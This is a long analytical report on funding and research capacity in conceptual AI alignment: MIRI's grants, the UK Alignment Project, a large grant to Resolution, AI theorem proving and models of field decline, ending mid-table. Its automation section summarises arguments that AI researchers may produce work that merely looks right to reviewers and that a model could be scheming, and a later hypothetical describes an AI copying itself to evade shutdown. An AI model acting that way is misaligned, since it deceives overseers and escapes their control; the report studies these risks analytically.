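Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research agenda. It wasn't convinced that MIRI's approach was worth more than other kinds of safety research, and it found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. It still gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017, according to its grant record, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The next grant, in 2019, was $2.65 million over two years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. In 2020, MIRI received $7.7 million over two years, which it called its largest grant to date (MIRI, 2020).

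Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI rose from $1.25 million a year under the 2017 grant to $3.85 million a year under the 2020 grant. MIRI expected the 2020 grant and the last instalment of the 2019 grant to cover about 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

The four grants total $14.6 million. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $16.6 million in a single batch to alignment projects that work with deep learning systems, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Some of those projects may have included theory, but the largest funder was spending heavily on work with real models two years before MIRI ended its agent foundations team.

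MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 meant that it didn't need to run another fundraiser until 2025. Grants made in 2022 and 2023 therefore understate how much money theorists had, because MIRI was paying its staff out of earlier gifts.

Rough estimates from public grant databases put AI safety grants in 2023 at $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mostly makes small grants to individuals. MIRI, which had already begun to move into communications, spent the equivalent of at most a tenth of that $80 million. Conceptual work as a whole may have received more than a tenth, since ARC and many independent researchers also needed funding, but the records don't show how much more.

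### Grants that resist classification

Most of MIRI's grants were for general support. The 2019 grant was meant to pay for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships, and much of MIRI's research at the time was engineering-heavy. Not all of the money went to agent foundations, and the funder's record doesn't show how much did.

The recipient's name can also mislead readers about whose work a grant funded. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $50,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about AI, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts*. In 2023 SFF gave ARC $325,000 for the team that tested models, not for ARC's theorists.

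Grants to individuals are also hard to classify as conceptual or empirical. The LTFF once paid $220,000 for a year of research into shard theory and interpretability, a mix of conceptual and empirical work in unknown proportions. Another researcher received about $30,000 for nine months of "independent research on AI safety", which could have been conceptual, empirical or both.

Databases can list different amounts for the same grant. Open Philanthropy lists its 2020 grant to MIRI as $7,703,750, but Good Ventures' page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million was originally going to come from a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, but Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership and other funders paid instead. Adding the two databases together would count most of the grant twice, and using only Good Ventures' would miss almost a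 fifth of it.

### MIRI after it ended the team

MIRI still had money when it ended its agent foundations team. Six months later, it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It could have kept paying a handful of theorists if its leaders had thought the work would succeed in time.

MIRI wrote in late 2024 that it didn't know how many funders of its alignment research would also support its new work in communications and policy. By December 2025 it expected its reserves to drop to $10 million without new donations, and set out to raise $6 million.

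MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million by the deadline, including $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). These gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's gift is larger than any Open Philanthropy grant MIRI announced during its years as a research group.

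Very little of this money is for conceptual research. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it about governance. MIRI's high income in 2026 therefore doesn't show that theory is doing well.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million, was the first large new source of money for theory after MIRI's change of course. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

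By then the programme had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages £450,000 per project, although grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. About one applicant in thirteen succeeded. The number of applications is good evidence that many academics will work on alignment if someone pays them, but some applicants presumably relabelled research they were already doing.

There are reasons to expect a lot of theory among the winners. UK AISI explained in its call for proposals that the programme favoured areas its organisers thought the safety community underrated. Two of the programme's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised it for seeking provable guarantees. But it also covered AI control, much of which is empirical.

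Public descriptions of five winning projects give a rough idea of the mix. Three come from the institute's announcement and two from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

| Project | What it does | Theory-led? |
|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | Models how training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system | Yes |
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Uses the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI | Yes |
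| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Van Roy, Johari) | Studies what data an AI needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences | Probably, if the main result is statistical theory |
| Precision optimisation (Silverstein, Ganguli) | Tests a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution | No, although the method comes from theory |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Builds a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | No |

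Two or three of the five are theory-led. Five out of sixty is a small sample, and the institute chose its three examples to show the programme's range, so the true proportion could easily be a quarter or three quarters. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects under the same programme that received $165,000 each for one year and draw on game theory, statistics and physics. The disciplines alone don't show whether these projects are theory-led, because physicists and statisticians also run experiments.

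If between a third and two thirds of the money went to theory-led projects, those projects received £9–18 million, or about $12–24 million at $1.35 to the pound. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy gave around $12 million to all technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The British programme may therefore have given more to theory in one round than Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder, gave to all alignment work in a year.

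The round may also have been a one-off. The institute first planned to open another in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely this year. The institute still expects to make other academic grants. Projects with one-year grants could run out of money in 2027 and have no obvious place to apply for more.

### Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution

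In August 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than 20 times MIRI's largest grant from the same funder. The grant is also about 400 times the $400,000 that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small group that does both conceptual and empirical work, was trying to raise for its expansion in 2026.

The guaranteed funding is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part includes a small budget for grants to outside alignment researchers and shared community services, but Resolution hasn't disclosed the amount.

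We need a total to see how the grant changed theory's share of funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 overview of grantmakers, lists how much each one gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The amounts add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion makes up more than half of the 2026 total. The compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, for instance when one funder gives to another. The totals also leave out most government grants and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

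No one publishes how much funding goes to theory-led work. If the 30 to 75 theory-led FTEs in 2025 each cost between $200,000 and $400,000, including overheads, the total would be $6–30 million, or 1% to 5% of that year's funding. If funders give $30 million to theory-led work outside Resolution in 2026, which is a guess, the Alignment Project might account for half of it, and the rest would have to cover ARC and all the smaller groups.

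If Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes the Resolution grant, everything else in the 2026 total comes to $1,640 million. Let *R* be the amount of the grant that we count, and *f* the fraction of it that pays for theory. Then

theory-led share = (30 + *fR*) / (1,640 + *R*),

with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| How to count the Resolution grant | *R* | *f* | Theory-led share |
|---|---|---|---|
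| Leave it out | 0 | – | 1.8% |
| Full $160 million | 160 | 1 | 10.6% |
| Base only | 108 | 1 | 7.9% |
| Base spread over two years | 54 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Base spread over three years | 36 | 1 | 3.9% |
| Base over three years, half for theory | 36 | 0.5 | 2.9% |

With the headline figure of $160 million, theory's share is almost six times as large as it would be without the grant. On the most cautious count, it is about 60% larger. The share would still rise on either count if the $30 million guess were different, because Resolution spends a much larger fraction of its money on theory than the average recipient does.

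The two- and three-year periods are assumptions, since Resolution hasn't said how long the grant lasts. Spreading only this grant over several years probably makes the figures for theory in those rows too low, because many of the other grants in the 2026 total must also run for more than a year. A proper comparison would use either amounts promised or yearly spending for every grant, but funders don't publish enough to work out yearly spending.

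The last row allows for Resolution's experiments, and half is again a guess. Much of the grant won't go on salaries, because Resolution plans to buy computing power for small and medium-sized experiments, and AI tokens (paid use of language models) to help its researchers develop theory. Suppose it spends $36 million a year, a third of it on computing, and each member of staff costs $500,000. It could then employ 48 people, some of them in operations. Dividing the whole $36 million by a salary would greatly overstate the number of theorists the grant can support, although spending on tokens could make each theorist more productive.

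The total more than tripled from 2025 to 2026. If theory-led work cost $18 million in 2025, near the middle of the range above, it would need about $59 million in 2026 to keep its share. The assumed $30 million is about half of that, so without Resolution, theory's share would have dropped sharply even though it received more money. Adding one year's share of Resolution's base funding, spread over three years, brings theory to $66 million if all of it pays for theory, or $48 million if half does. Theory's share of spending may therefore have only held steady. If we count money promised instead of money spent, the same calculation shows a clear rise.

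### Money that hasn't arrived yet

Resolution hopes for a wave of donations from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. So far this is mostly a hope. The *Bulletin* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after nothing in 2025. But the part of its work that covers safety also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. There is no documented grant from the foundation to a theory-led group, nor any from Anthropic's shareholders. (Both companies did back the Alignment Project.)

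A new grantmaker, Lightcone Commons, expects to give $20 million in 2026 and will announce the results of its first round on 23 October. Independent researchers and small groups can apply, so the first list of grants will be worth checking to see whether it includes theorists.

Most of the expected growth may well go to other kinds of work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose research is largely empirical, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, SFF and the science foundation Schmidt Sciences (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). That is about as much as the Alignment Project shared among sixty projects.

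### Did agent foundations gain anything?

Funding for conceptual work in the narrow sense has grown slightly. Demski was raising money on Patreon in 2024. He and his four colleagues now work for Resolution, which says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. If each of the five costs $400,000 to $600,000 a year, Resolution spends $2–3 million a year on agent foundations. That is less than 0.2% of the money funders expect to give in 2026.

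It's unknown whether this is more than MIRI used to spend on the same research, because MIRI never published what it spent on the team. Agent foundations has probably recovered most of what it lost in 2024, perhaps all of it, but there's no sign that it has grown as the rest of theory has.

Little money is available to newcomers outside Resolution. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on one of the oldest topics in agent foundations. In its first round, which closed in August 2026, over 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million, and the fund awarded eight grants totaling $132,000.

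Even in this round, most of the money went to experiments. The largest grant, $35,000, is for testing how corrigible models are and trying to train them to be more so. Two others, of $20,000 each, fund a study of corrigibility inside language models and a training method that lets a model flag its own bad behaviour. Only two grants seem to be mainly for theory. One pays a philosophy graduate and an economist to define corrigibility formally and prove that it leads to properties such as accepting shutdown. The other supports a small group that studies the incentives of AI agents. These two grants total $40,000, about 30% of the round.

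The fund's manager was a little shocked when a student who had been studying corrigibility purely in theory applied for money to train a model. The manager gave him $3,000 anyway, partly to keep him thinking about corrigibility, and hopes the training won't distract him from the theory. A future count that relies on the grant's title would classify him as an experimental researcher.

For independent theorists, the loss of small grants may matter more than Resolution's arrival. The *Bulletin* puts the LTFF at about $3 million and notes that its past payouts were higher. The fund is in transition and may pay late. Resolution's outside grants could fill some of this gap, but it hasn't announced any.

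### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Under the assumptions above, its single grant pays for over half of all theory-led work in 2026 ($36–54 million of $66–84 million, if the whole grant goes to theory). MIRI was in a safer position in 2020, when it had other large donors besides Open Philanthropy, which covered about 60% of its budget.

Several of the other sources aren't really independent either. Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI its $10 million, and is helping to start Lightcone Commons. Researchers whom Resolution supports with outside grants would also be paid with Coefficient Giving's money. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest in alignment theory, or lost much of their fortune, the field could lose several apparently separate funders at once.

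A large funder has advantages, though. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution, and a dozen smaller donors would probably not have agreed on $160 million. A rich funder can also afford to support research it has doubts about, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI. But the risk is greatest when the grant comes up for renewal. Theory can take many years to produce anything useful, and the conditions on the $52 million concern hiring and computing, which are much easier to check than whether a theorem will matter.

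Once Resolution has shown that researchers can make progress on alignment with heavy help from AI, it wants to raise money from several sources, which would make it less dependent on Coefficient Giving. This plan also gives Resolution a reason to favour results that new donors can recognise quickly, and agent foundations is not an obvious source of such results.

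## How well does headcount measure research capacity?

A field's research capacity, or its ability to produce good research, depends on headcount and money, but also on how experienced the researchers are, whether they can stay with a hard problem for years, and how much of the work AI can do for them. Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on AI tokens, so it could get more research done without hiring anybody. A field can also keep all its positions and still lose much of its capacity.

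### Fellows and long-serving researchers

Suppose ten theorists with a decade of experience leave alignment, and 30 newcomers arrive on three-month fellowships. Headcount would triple, but the fellows would supply 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 full-time-equivalent (FTE) years of work, compared with 10 a year from the theorists they replaced. An FTE count would show this 25% fall but miss several other losses.

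The fellows have to learn the subject first. If each spends one month of the three reading, only 5 FTE-years are left for research. Mentoring each fellow for half a day a week also takes a tenth of a full-time job, or 0.75 FTE-years for all 30 over the three months. Only experienced researchers can do this, and ten of them have just left.

Researchers who leave also take their knowledge of failed ideas with them. Someone who has worked on decision theory for ten years has seen plenty of promising definitions fail. Researchers rarely publish such failures, so a newcomer on a three-month fellowship may well spend it on a known dead end. Three months is also too short to learn to judge which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Resolution describes this judgement as tacit knowledge, which people acquire through long experience and intensive mentorship.

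If ten of the 30 fellows are still doing theory in 2036, the field will again have ten experienced researchers. An FTE count overstates the fellows' capacity while they are learning and doesn't rise as they improve, because a theorist who becomes twice as good still counts as one FTE. Programmes like Iliad's are therefore mostly an investment in later capacity.

Experience has drawbacks too. Ten people who spent a decade at one institute may share a mistaken assumption that a newcomer would question. Resolution isn't recruiting beginners, but it writes that new ideas and research directions will be especially valuable once AI can do much of the work, and that healthy sciences have usually had strong exchange between generations.

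For now, experienced researchers are scarcer than money. Resolution says the shortage of researchers who could help found new teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending the money available, and admits that its own recruiting could make the shortage worse. If it hired the leader of a five-person theory group, the field's headcount wouldn't change, but the other four would lose the person who chose their problems and trained them.

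Bringing experienced people together could also increase what they achieve. Resolution argues that if superintelligence is a few years away, separate groups that share ideas only every six months will get very few rounds of exchange. Three years would allow six, while colleagues in one building can talk every day. The argument suits an organisation that wants to hire from everyone else, and its main evidence is that Resolution's founders' two teams had worked well together. But it is plausible, and if it's right, moving people between employers can raise capacity without changing the headcount.

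### Who can afford years without a paper?

Some problems produce nothing publishable for years. A theorist on a one-year grant has to apply for the next one after perhaps eight months and needs something to show by then, so it is sensible to choose a smaller problem. Those who stick with the large one still lose time, since two months of applications a year add up to six months over three years. The one-year grants that some Canadian projects received from the Alignment Project could easily have these effects.

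An institute with unrestricted funds can wait longer for results. MIRI had general grants and reserves, so its researchers didn't need to publish to get paid. But they could spend years on something that didn't work, as in the failed push of 2020 and 2021. Because the work was private, outsiders had little chance to notice the trouble earlier.

MIRI's leaders also had more of this freedom than its theorists did, as the end of the agent foundations team showed. A tenured professor has more personal security but also has to teach and do administrative work. Murfet gained time for alignment research by giving up tenure, but lost the strongest protection an academic can have.

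A post inside an AI company comes with a salary, computing power and early access to the best models. But Resolution argues that safety research at the companies has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that urgent work can draw in even people who were promised different work. Resolution has a reason to say this because it competes with the companies for staff, but DeepMind's own account of how its safety researchers moved closer to the Gemini teams lends the argument some support.

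An FTE count should reflect changes in how researchers divide their time, but nobody publishes that information. People who compile these counts rely on job titles and team pages, so a theorist who now spends four days a week working on a current model probably still counts as 1 FTE of conceptual research.

Resolution's researchers fall somewhere in between. They don't have to apply for their own grants, but Resolution is planning around the possibility that superintelligence arrives in the next few years, which discourages ten-year projects as much as a grant deadline does. If theory jobs have moved from institutes that allow slow work to grants, companies and organisations that need results soon, the capacity for slow work would have fallen even if headcount has been steady since 2023. It is unknown how many jobs in 2023 really allowed slow work.

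### Can theory make automated research safer?

Resolution's plan depends heavily on AI doing much of the research. Resolution points out that coding agents have improved quickly since late 2025, so they can now run experiments, and that AI has begun to solve open mathematical problems. Its main example is the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof in May 2026, which it mentions in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

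Real progress is hard to tell from apparent progress. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 research ideas, of which 10 are good. An experimental test that passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones leaves 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones. If researchers also require a proof, and that test is equally accurate, about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones remain. Nearly half of the remaining ideas are then good, compared with a twelfth after one test.

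Resolution argues that a field with both theory and experiments can safely hand more of its work to AI. It claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and even a rough proof is worth hundreds. These numbers are slogans, but the reasoning holds as long as proofs and experiments fail in different ways.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Resolution's founders Irving and Pfau co-wrote, makes the best case against relying on automation. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Before releasing a new AI, its developers need a reliable estimate of the probability that it is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. The paper claims that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research tries to sabotage it.

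The argument starts with "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. To find out whether a powerful AI is dangerous, developers have to test it indirectly, for instance with honesty tests, because they can't simply release it and watch what it does. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour in the real world. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. An AI trained to win human approval will therefore learn to produce research that looks right to people, and its remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

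AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. The paper's example is a research agent that gives a test file a name containing the word "scheming", which tips off the model it is testing. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment they might be discovered only after a dangerous AI has been released.

Combining many results is another problem. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new AI is scheming. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each of which would certainly appear if the AI were safe and would have a 50% chance of appearing if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming drops to 1 in 1,025, or 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would have been reassuring either way. Then the chance of scheming is

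(0.2 + 0.8/1,024) / (1 + 0.2 + 0.8/1,024),

or about 17%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI probably share more of them. Resolution's two tests would also become less useful if the same AI made the same mistake in the proof and in the experiment.

These objections apply less to proofs than to most alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a "crisp" task, where experts reliably agree on what is correct. On this point they support Resolution's case for theory. But whether a theorem is relevant to the AI a company is about to release is still a fuzzy question, which is why Resolution wants experiments as well as proofs.

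So far, AI has done best on alignment problems that are easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures for which public benchmarks or automated audits could measure improvement. It warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which describes much conceptual work.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

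The evidence that AI can prove theorems is much stronger. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

The model didn't solve all of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each attempt took three hours, including the failures, the model spent about 32 hours per family of results. That is still very little time for problems that, in some cases, experts had failed to solve for decades. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had already said that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to nearly that of a top researcher within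 the year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

OpenAI warned that results without a formal version might contain errors. A formal version is a translation of the proof into a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Only 127 of the solved problems had a formal version at release, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). That is about a third of the 372 solved.

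The warning proved correct within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true share with problems is probably higher, because these were found almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

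Even with these errors, a system like this could greatly help alignment theorists who already have a precise question. Resolution mentions that research on heuristic arguments, ARC's subject, keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory. A small group with a backlog of such conjectures might now settle them in weeks instead of years, and a headcount would not reflect that gain.

### Proving the theorem is not the hardest part

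Alignment theorists often don't have a precise question. *Resolution* says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and it is probably even harder in alignment, where researchers still argue about what words like "agent" and "corrigible" should mean.

Suppose a theorist defines "accepting shutdown" as never doing anything to change the chance that somebody presses the off button. An AI mathematician might quickly find a design that meets this definition and prove in Lean that it does. But an AI that copies itself to another computer also meets the definition, because copying makes the button useless without changing the chance that somebody presses it. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the mistake is in the definition, and a computer can't check a definition against a requirement the theorist forgot to write down.

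A milder version of this problem has already come up in mathematics. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion, came with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's. The problem is milder here because mathematicians can compare the code with an official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, while the alignment problem has no official statement.

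AI may also be getting better at choosing questions. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its problems itself, because they are so specific that nobody at the company seems likely to have thought of them (Infobae notes that OpenAI didn't answer a question about this). But a new question isn't necessarily a good one. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant, Infobae reports.

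How much extra capacity AI provides depends on how theorists spend their week. Suppose they spend 40% of it on proofs and 60% on choosing problems, framing definitions and judging results. If AI makes the proofs ten times as fast, a week's work takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of a week, so a theorist gets about 1.6 times as much done. If checking the AI's output takes another tenth of a week, that falls to about 1.35 times. Even with instant, flawless proofs, the theorist would get less than 1.7 times as much done. These estimates are probably too low in the long run, because faster proofs would also let theorists test definitions faster by seeing what follows from them.

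AI could also harm the field in the long term. Beginners in mathematics acquire judgement partly by struggling through proofs. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt sees a chance that human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost". If something similar happened in alignment theory, AI would increase the field's output now but leave fewer people who can tell whether that output matters.

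AI can also change theory's share of capacity when its share of people stays the same. Let *s* be the conceptual share of FTEs, and suppose AI multiplies the output of conceptual researchers by *a* and everyone else's by *b*. The conceptual share of capacity is then

*as* / (*as* + *b*(1 − *s*)).

If *s* is 10%, *a* is 1.35 and *b* is 3, the share of capacity is only about 5%. Swapping *a* and *b* raises it to about 20%. Nobody has measured either multiplier for alignment research. Experimenters at AI companies may well have the larger multiplier for now, because they can use models that outsiders can't. Resolution expects companies may refuse to share their most capable models with independent groups that lack good security, which an independent theorist can't pay for.

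### Adjusting the headcount

The next table shows how much these factors could matter. It starts with 45 theory-led FTEs in late 2023 and 70 in late 2026, both within the ranges estimated from the surveys. The adjustments are invented. A newcomer counts as half an experienced researcher, and the number of newcomers rises from 15 to 35. The share of time people can spend on long problems falls from 70% to 60%. AI makes theorists 1.35 times as productive in 2026 and has no effect in 2023.

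| Measure | Late 2023 | Late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs | 45 | 70 | +56% |
| Adjusted for experience | 37.5 | 52.5 | +40% |
| Also adjusted for time on long problems | 26.3 | 31.5 | +20% |
| Also adjusted for AI assistance | 26.3 | 42.5 | +62% |

With these numbers, headcount overstates the growth in capacity before AI assistance is included and slightly understates it afterward. Different numbers would change this result. The adjustment for experience would raise the growth figure if experienced people had moved into theory from pure mathematics and newcomers had become rarer. The adjustment for time would also raise it if theorists had moved from short grants to secure jobs. AI assistance could lower it if people spent more time checking plausible but wrong proofs than AI saved them.

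The table also counts two newcomers as equivalent to one experienced researcher. That may be reasonable for working through a list of conjectures, but two newcomers won't necessarily find the right definition.

Headcount probably needs a different correction for agent foundations than for the rest of theory. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat are all still working on agent foundations, so it has kept more of its experience than the end of MIRI's team would suggest. But much of their work is finding the right concepts, so AI that proves theorems will probably help them less than it helps researchers who already have conjectures to settle.

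## What follows if the number of researchers fell?

Fewer people may do conceptual alignment research now than in late 2023. Based on the surveys, a decline is slightly more likely than not for agent foundations and rather unlikely for theory-led research as a whole, so the question of what would follow from a decline matters most for agent foundations.

A smaller group isn't necessarily a problem, since researchers would be right to leave if their questions had been answered. Rebuilding the group makes sense only if the questions still matter, few people know how to work on them, and that knowledge would be hard to recover. Rebuilding becomes urgent if the group is now too small to replace the people it loses.

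### Do the questions still matter?

Nobody has worked out how to design a capable agent that accepts being switched off, or when an agent that rewrites itself will keep its goals. MIRI's leaders stopped supporting this research because they expected it to take too long, which doesn't make the questions less important. But developers may never need the answers if experiments on each generation of AI reliably show how to make the next one safe. Christiano's estimate of a 20–30% chance that existing methods fail is a reason to want a second approach, though ARC's work on neural networks could also provide one.

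A sceptic could add that the departures were a sensible response to slow progress. Suppose a funder in 2014 gave agent foundations a 30% chance of being on the right track and, if it was, a 50% chance of producing a major result within ten years. After ten years without one, the funder's estimate of the chance that it was on the right track should drop to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. A drop that large could justify moving some people to other work, but it would justify moving everyone only if the programme had been barely worth funding at 30%.

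### How hard is lost knowledge to recover?

Theorists who leave take their knowledge of failed ideas with them, and agent foundations has few people to spare, with perhaps 15 to 45 FTEs in late 2026.

Mathematicians once abandoned a field that still had plenty of open problems. In the 1970s, William Thurston proved major results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Thurston recalls in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that a dramatic exodus began within a couple of years, as people advised each other to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". He thought many interesting questions remained and that neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had stayed. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he believed a whole group of mathematicians had misunderstood the state of the subject. His 1976 paper, which had supposedly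 finished it off, called for further work.

Work on some of Thurston's problems resumed decades later, when the mathematician Gaël Meigniez returned to his ideas and obtained unexpected new results. So people can revive an abandoned theory, at least when its proofs are in print, but alignment researchers may not have decades to wait. MIRI's closure could similarly discourage newcomers, though by making the subject look hopeless rather than finished.

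Larger studies also suggest that researchers are hard to replace. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with damage from wartime bombing. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of the physical capital, such as buildings and equipment, reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. But many of the dismissed scientists continued their careers abroad, so Germany's loss was larger than the world's. MIRI's loss may likewise be larger than the field's, since at least three of its former theorists now work at Resolution.

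A loss of funding can do similar damage. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) studied the US military's withdrawal from university research. Military funding for this research had fallen by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s, and it never fully recovered. Universities ended up with fewer scientists, fewer new PhDs and less research. Early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave academia, and many went into industry.

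Science-based defence patents at first increased in the technologies most exposed to the cuts, then declined over the long run. A steady flow of agent foundations papers after 2024 would therefore be only weak evidence that the field is healthy, because some will report work that began before the closures.

### When does a group fail to replace itself?

A simple model shows how a group can decline even while it trains people. The rates here are invented. Suppose 25% of researchers leave each year, and each member of the group trains an average of 0.2 successors a year. A group of 100 would lose 25 people and gain 20, so it would end the year with 95. In general, if a fraction *d* leaves and each member trains *r* successors, a group of size *N* becomes

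*N*(1 − *d* + *r*).

The group shrinks whenever *r* is smaller than *d*. Each researcher here would have to train 0.25 successors a year, or one every four years, to keep the group the same size. A group that shrinks by 5% a year takes more than 13 years to halve, so a funder would have some time to act.

The break-even rate is higher if people who leave train nobody in their final year. The 75 who stay would then train 15 successors, and the group would shrink by 10%. Each of them would need to train one successor every three years to stop the decline.

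Each mentor has to take on even more trainees if a newcomer needs three years of experience before training anyone else. If newcomers, like mentors, leave at 25% a year, only 42% of them stay that long, and each mentor has to take on about 0.6 trainees a year to keep the number of mentors steady.

So far the model has no minimum size, since a group of 10 shrinks at the same rate as a group of 1,000. A minimum appears only if small groups train fewer successors per person. They might have too few people to run a course, or nobody who shares a particular newcomer's interests. Suppose that

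*r* = 0.4*N* / (*N* + 10).

A group of 10 then trains 0.2 successors per member each year and shrinks by 5%, while a group of 30 trains 0.3 per member and grows by 5%. Groups of fewer than about 17 people shrink, and larger ones grow.

Whether a group can sustain itself above a certain size matters a lot to a funder. If it can, a single grant that takes a group from 10 people to 20 could be enough. If it can't, the extra people will leave at the old rate, and the funder will have to get people to stay longer or pay for more training.

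Small groups also depend more on luck. If each of five people has a 25% chance of leaving in a given year, there is about a 10% chance that at least three will leave. This assumes that they decide separately, but the five named members of Resolution's agent foundations team share an employer, and a single decision could end all their posts, as happened at MIRI.

The rates at which agent foundations loses and trains researchers are unknown. If 25% of researchers left each year, a field of 15 to 45 FTEs would need to gain about 4 to 11 long-term researchers a year to avoid shrinking. Iliad's courses may well bring in enough beginners, but few of the students have a job lined up.

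### Evidence on critical mass

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used the British government's 2008 assessment of university research to look for a minimum group size. Expert panels had graded the work of each university's group in a subject, from unclassified to world-leading. Kenna and Berche turned each group's grades into one quality score and plotted it against the group's number of researchers.

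In most subjects, research quality rose with group size up to a certain point, then rose more slowly or levelled off. Kenna and Berche explain this by arguing that a group of *N* people has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs of collaborators, but each person can work closely with only so many others. They define the critical mass as half the group size at which the slope changes. Between the critical mass and that size, an additional researcher raises the total quality of research by more than they would in a larger group.

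| Subject | Groups assessed | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
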